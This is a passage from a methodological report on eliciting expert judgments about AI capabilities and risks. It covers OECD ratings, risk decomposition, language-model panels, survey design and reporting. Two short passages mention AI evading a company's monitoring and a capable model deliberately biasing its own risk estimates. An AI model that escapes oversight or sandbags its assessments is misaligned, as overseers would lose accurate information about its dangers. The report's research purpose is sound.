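| | 2016 pilot | By 2022 |
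|---|---|---|
| System to imagine | Whatever a team could build in a year for $1 million | One system for all the questions, built with existing techniques |
| Information about the test | Instructions on the task | Also a document on what the test measures, what makes questions hard and how graders score them, with sample questions |
| Answer | Yes, No or Maybe | Confidence that the system could do the task, or "Don't know", with reasons |
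| Procedure | Two-day meeting | Online survey, then a three-hour online meeting |

Baret and colleagues report that the experts then understood the task better, but their numbers still varied widely in every study. Between 2016 and the later assessments, agreement rose on literacy but not numeracy. In discussion, however, the experts largely agreed about what AI could do in numeracy, so some of the disagreement in the ratings came from how they read the question or from research that only some of them knew about.

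Another weakness of the procedure was that the ratings reflected what the experts thought before they heard one another's evidence. Many said during the meeting how they would revise their ratings, but none did so when the OECD invited them to afterward.

The new scale also combined two judgments in one number. An answer of 75% could mean that the system would get the question right three times out of four, or that the expert was 75% sure it would always get it right. Asking separately for the success rate and the expert's confidence would take longer but remove the ambiguity.

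The OECD has since turned to direct tests of AI where they exist. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales with five levels each, based on benchmarks and competitions, and on expert judgment where those are lacking. The first ratings described AI as of November 2024, so they are now well out of date. The OECD planned to start a monthly expert survey in 2026 on abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. According to the European Commission, the project's priorities for 2026 are to keep the scales current and to link AI capabilities to job tasks.

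### How finely to divide a risk

Experts can often judge a large risk more easily in parts, but each part adds questions for them to answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes one of the most detailed elicitations so far, which splits the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

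For most of these quantities, experts imagine AI systems at about five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the system can solve. A typical question is how likely a crime group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has an AI that can solve coding tasks up to the difficulty of task X. In both rounds of the IDEA protocol, experts answer each question with four numbers: a low, a high and a best estimate, plus their confidence in the range.

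With 20 quantities, each expert would give 400 numbers per round. The researchers save time by not asking how AI changes steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without it. Even so, one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

The researchers also used choices to order the benchmark tasks by difficulty. A language model scored each task separately, then ranked the tasks by repeatedly picking the easiest one left, and again by repeatedly picking the hardest. A Borda count merged the three orders. Human specialists ranked the tasks in a similar order. Choices work well here because the researchers only need to know which tasks are harder, not by how much.

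Dividing a risk into many steps shows which step matters most, but it can make the estimate worse. An expert who judges whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed. If the researchers list the possible routes instead, they will miss some, and the experts may imagine different versions of each. The product of their answers could then be the probability of an attack that none of them had in mind.

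Levy and colleagues drafted their survey three times. The first draft covered every variable in their risk model, and participants found it slow and hard to reason about. In the second, participants made one overall judgment about each item, but they had to keep too many factors in mind at once, and the researchers couldn't tell which factor had driven the answers. In the final draft, participants rated each item on four questions: how realistic it was, how much AI persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision, how often such decisions arise, and how much damage they would do. They then ranked the five items by overall risk. No participants complained about the level of detail in this version.

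Nearly every item received every rank from first to last. The ratings and written reasons helped to explain this disagreement, which the rankings alone could not have done. Experts who ranked an item as riskier tended to think that persuasion would work better there. Some gave low estimates because they assumed that a company's monitoring would stop the AI, while others assumed that the AI had already got past it.

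One participant also used the ranking scale backward, which the researchers confirmed and corrected. A reversed ranking can look normal, so ratings from the same person are a useful check. But the top rating for the effect of persuasion was "30+%", so an expert who expected an increase of 31 points gave the same answer as one who expected 90.

The specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were skeptical of very detailed models when data are scarce, because the extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. They disagreed about how much detail is right. Levy and colleagues' third draft is a sensible starting point for a short survey, because a few separate questions are enough to show where experts disagree. A company deciding which step of an attack to defend against may still need the longer method.

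### Language models as panelists

A panel of language models can answer hundreds of questions quickly, so researchers have begun to test whether it could replace human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and each persona made an estimate with reasons. In the studies that copied human panels, the personas also saw an anonymous summary and revised their estimates, as in a Delphi study.

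The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one result at a time from three cybersecurity benchmarks and had a panel estimate the hidden success rate from the remaining results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading models used, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the names of the AI systems and benchmarks were removed, the estimates became little better than noise, so the panels were relying on prior information about the systems.

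Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than predicting a catastrophe, so Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat earlier studies of human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware with an AI's help, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel and Claude Opus 4.1 within 12.8. Because the human panels disagreed so much, a model's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

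The models' uncertainty estimates were less reliable than their best guesses. On the benchmark questions, the personas' plausible ranges contained the true value 39% to 80% of the time. In a study of ransomware, answers from personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after the personas saw the summary. Answers from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than a panel of five experts. Using several models helps, although models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

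Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic concern about using language models to estimate the dangers of language models. The tool is based on the same technology as the thing it measures, and a very capable model might even deliberately bias its answers. Officials may also trust a human panel more, regardless of its accuracy. Still, some workshop participants wanted researchers to test language models as judges, because few people know both AI and a field such as biology well.

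Lorenz and Fritz varied the evidence, the personas, the model and the wording of one question. None of their main experiments compared choosing, ranking and rating, so we don't know whether a language-model panel's answers change with the format as people's do. Models and people could respond differently, since adding near-copies of a wrong option can sharply lower a language model's accuracy.

The wording test suggests that researchers could more safely use these panels to find ambiguities in a draft questionnaire, then correct them before asking human experts. One question about ransom payments gave two figures, 30% for the share of victims who pay and $550,000 for the amount they give. Most of the personas multiplied the two and started from about $165,000, although the question was only about the amount paid by victims who do pay. When Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates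 came within 6% of the human median.

### A design for 30 experts and 12 risks

A government office might want to know which of 12 AI risks to work on first and roughly how likely each one is. It may be able to recruit only 30 experts. The OECD contacted 170 experienced computer scientists for one of its studies, and 18 completed the survey. At that rate, the office would have to invite about 280 people to get a panel of 30. Payment seems to help, since more than half of those offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-author credit.

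The questionnaire should first define each risk, the level of harm that counts and the deadline. The experts then compare risks in pairs and say which is more likely to cause that level of harm by the deadline. Some pairs include an anchor event, and the experts also give separate probabilities for a few risks.

| Part | Total judgments | Per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the 12 risks with one another | 66 pairs × 10 = 660 | 22 |
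| Comparing each risk with two anchor events | 24 pairs × 10 = 240 | 8 |
| Separate probabilities for four risks | 4 × 30 = 120 | 4 |

To spread the work evenly, the office can divide the panel into ten groups of three. Each group judges all 66 pairs once, with 22 pairs per expert. Dividing the pairs at random, separately for each group, prevents the same pairs from always being assigned together. If a group includes experts from different fields, no field will dominate the answers about any one risk.

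The two anchor events should be easy to understand, one more likely than most of the risks and the other less likely. The chance of a given dice roll is known exactly, but van der Gaag and colleagues found that questions based on lotteries took their cancer specialists a long time and were often hard to imagine. Recorded events from the experts' own field may work better, if the experts know how common they are.

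The analyst can check the figures derived from the comparisons against the experts' separate probabilities for four risks. The office can choose these risks after seeing the order, taking the highest, the lowest and two in between. If the comparisons suggest 4% for a risk and the experts' median is 5%, the two results support each other. If the comparisons suggest 0.1% instead, the office should publish both numbers, because the experts' answers depend on the method and neither figure is clearly right.

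The whole questionnaire would take about 12 minutes at the speed of the reactor instructors who compared operator errors in the 1984 study. Half an hour is more realistic because AI risks take longer to read about.

Ten judgments are too few to settle any single pair. If experts were evenly divided, a split of 7–3 or wider would still occur about a third of the time by chance. The overall ranking is more reliable because each risk appears in 110 comparisons. If those judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error on a risk's share of wins would be about 9 percentage points. They are not independent because each expert judges the same risk three or four times. If each expert always judged it the same way, the margin would be about 18 points. This design can therefore separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not risks ranked next to each other.

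If the office wanted to know where to spend money rather than which risks are most likely, it should use a different comparison question, such as "which would you fund first?" The anchor events would then be useless, and the separate probabilities would be the only estimates of likelihood.

### Can 30 experts test the format?

The office might want to check whether its format affected the result by giving half the experts another version. With 15 experts per version, chance alone can produce very large differences. For an item that about half of them pick, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two shares is

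1.96 × √(0.25/15 + 0.25/15) = 0.36

or about 36 percentage points. If nine of 15 experts picked cyberattack in one version and four of 15 in the other, the shares would be 60% and 27%, and the difference could still be luck. Most format effects are much smaller. Detecting a gap of 8 points with a probability of 80% would take about 600 experts per version, or more than four times the whole Delphi panel of 272 for both versions together. If the office found no significant difference between two groups of 15, it would have almost no evidence that the format was harmless.

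Having every expert answer in both formats gives a more precise comparison, because differences of opinion between the two groups no longer matter. Only experts who change their answers affect the result. If a fifth of the 30 experts did so, the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.2/30) = 0.16

or about 16 points. That is less than half as wide, although it would still miss an 8-point effect. The researcher can also see which experts changed and ask them why.

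The first answer may influence the second. Experts may remember what they said and try to be consistent, which would hide a real effect. Ranking the risks first can also lower the ratings that follow. A gap of several weeks reduces the memory problem, but some experts will drop out, and others will change their minds because of news about AI.

Randomizing which format comes first helps balance these influences, but it can't show that they are absent. A test of whether the order mattered would compare 15 experts with 15 others, and the margin of error is again about 36 points. A small panel should therefore use two formats mainly to find disagreements worth discussing, and rely on larger experiments to estimate the usual size of format effects.

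### What to publish

Readers need the exact question, the full list of options (including any "none" or "other"), the number of items each expert could pick, and the number of experts who answered. For example, a report might say that 30 experts each picked three of 12 listed risks for new funding, and that 14 of them (47%) picked cyberattack, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random.

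How experts' ratings are combined matters even when every expert judges the same concrete tasks. In the OECD's 2021 study, experts rated each question on a scale from "0% – No" to "100% – Yes". In its simplest count, the OECD treated 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and took the majority's answer. Two other counts used more of the information in the ratings. Depending on the count, the OECD found that AI could answer 80% to 83% of the literacy questions and 66% to 73% of the numeracy questions. Publishing only one numeracy figure would have hidden this variation.

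The spread of the answers is just as important, because an average can hide a divided panel. Anonymized individual answers are better still, because other researchers can pool them differently or look for groups of experts who disagree. Levy and colleagues published their questionnaire and anonymized data. Lorenz and Fritz found few studies they could compare with their language-model panels, partly because researchers rarely release each expert's estimates.

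Some numbers may be too sensitive to publish, such as the chance of success at each step of a biological attack. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favored sharing general findings widely and reserving such details for trusted organizations. A researcher who withholds these details can usually still publish the number of options, the pooling rule and a general version of the question, and say what is missing.
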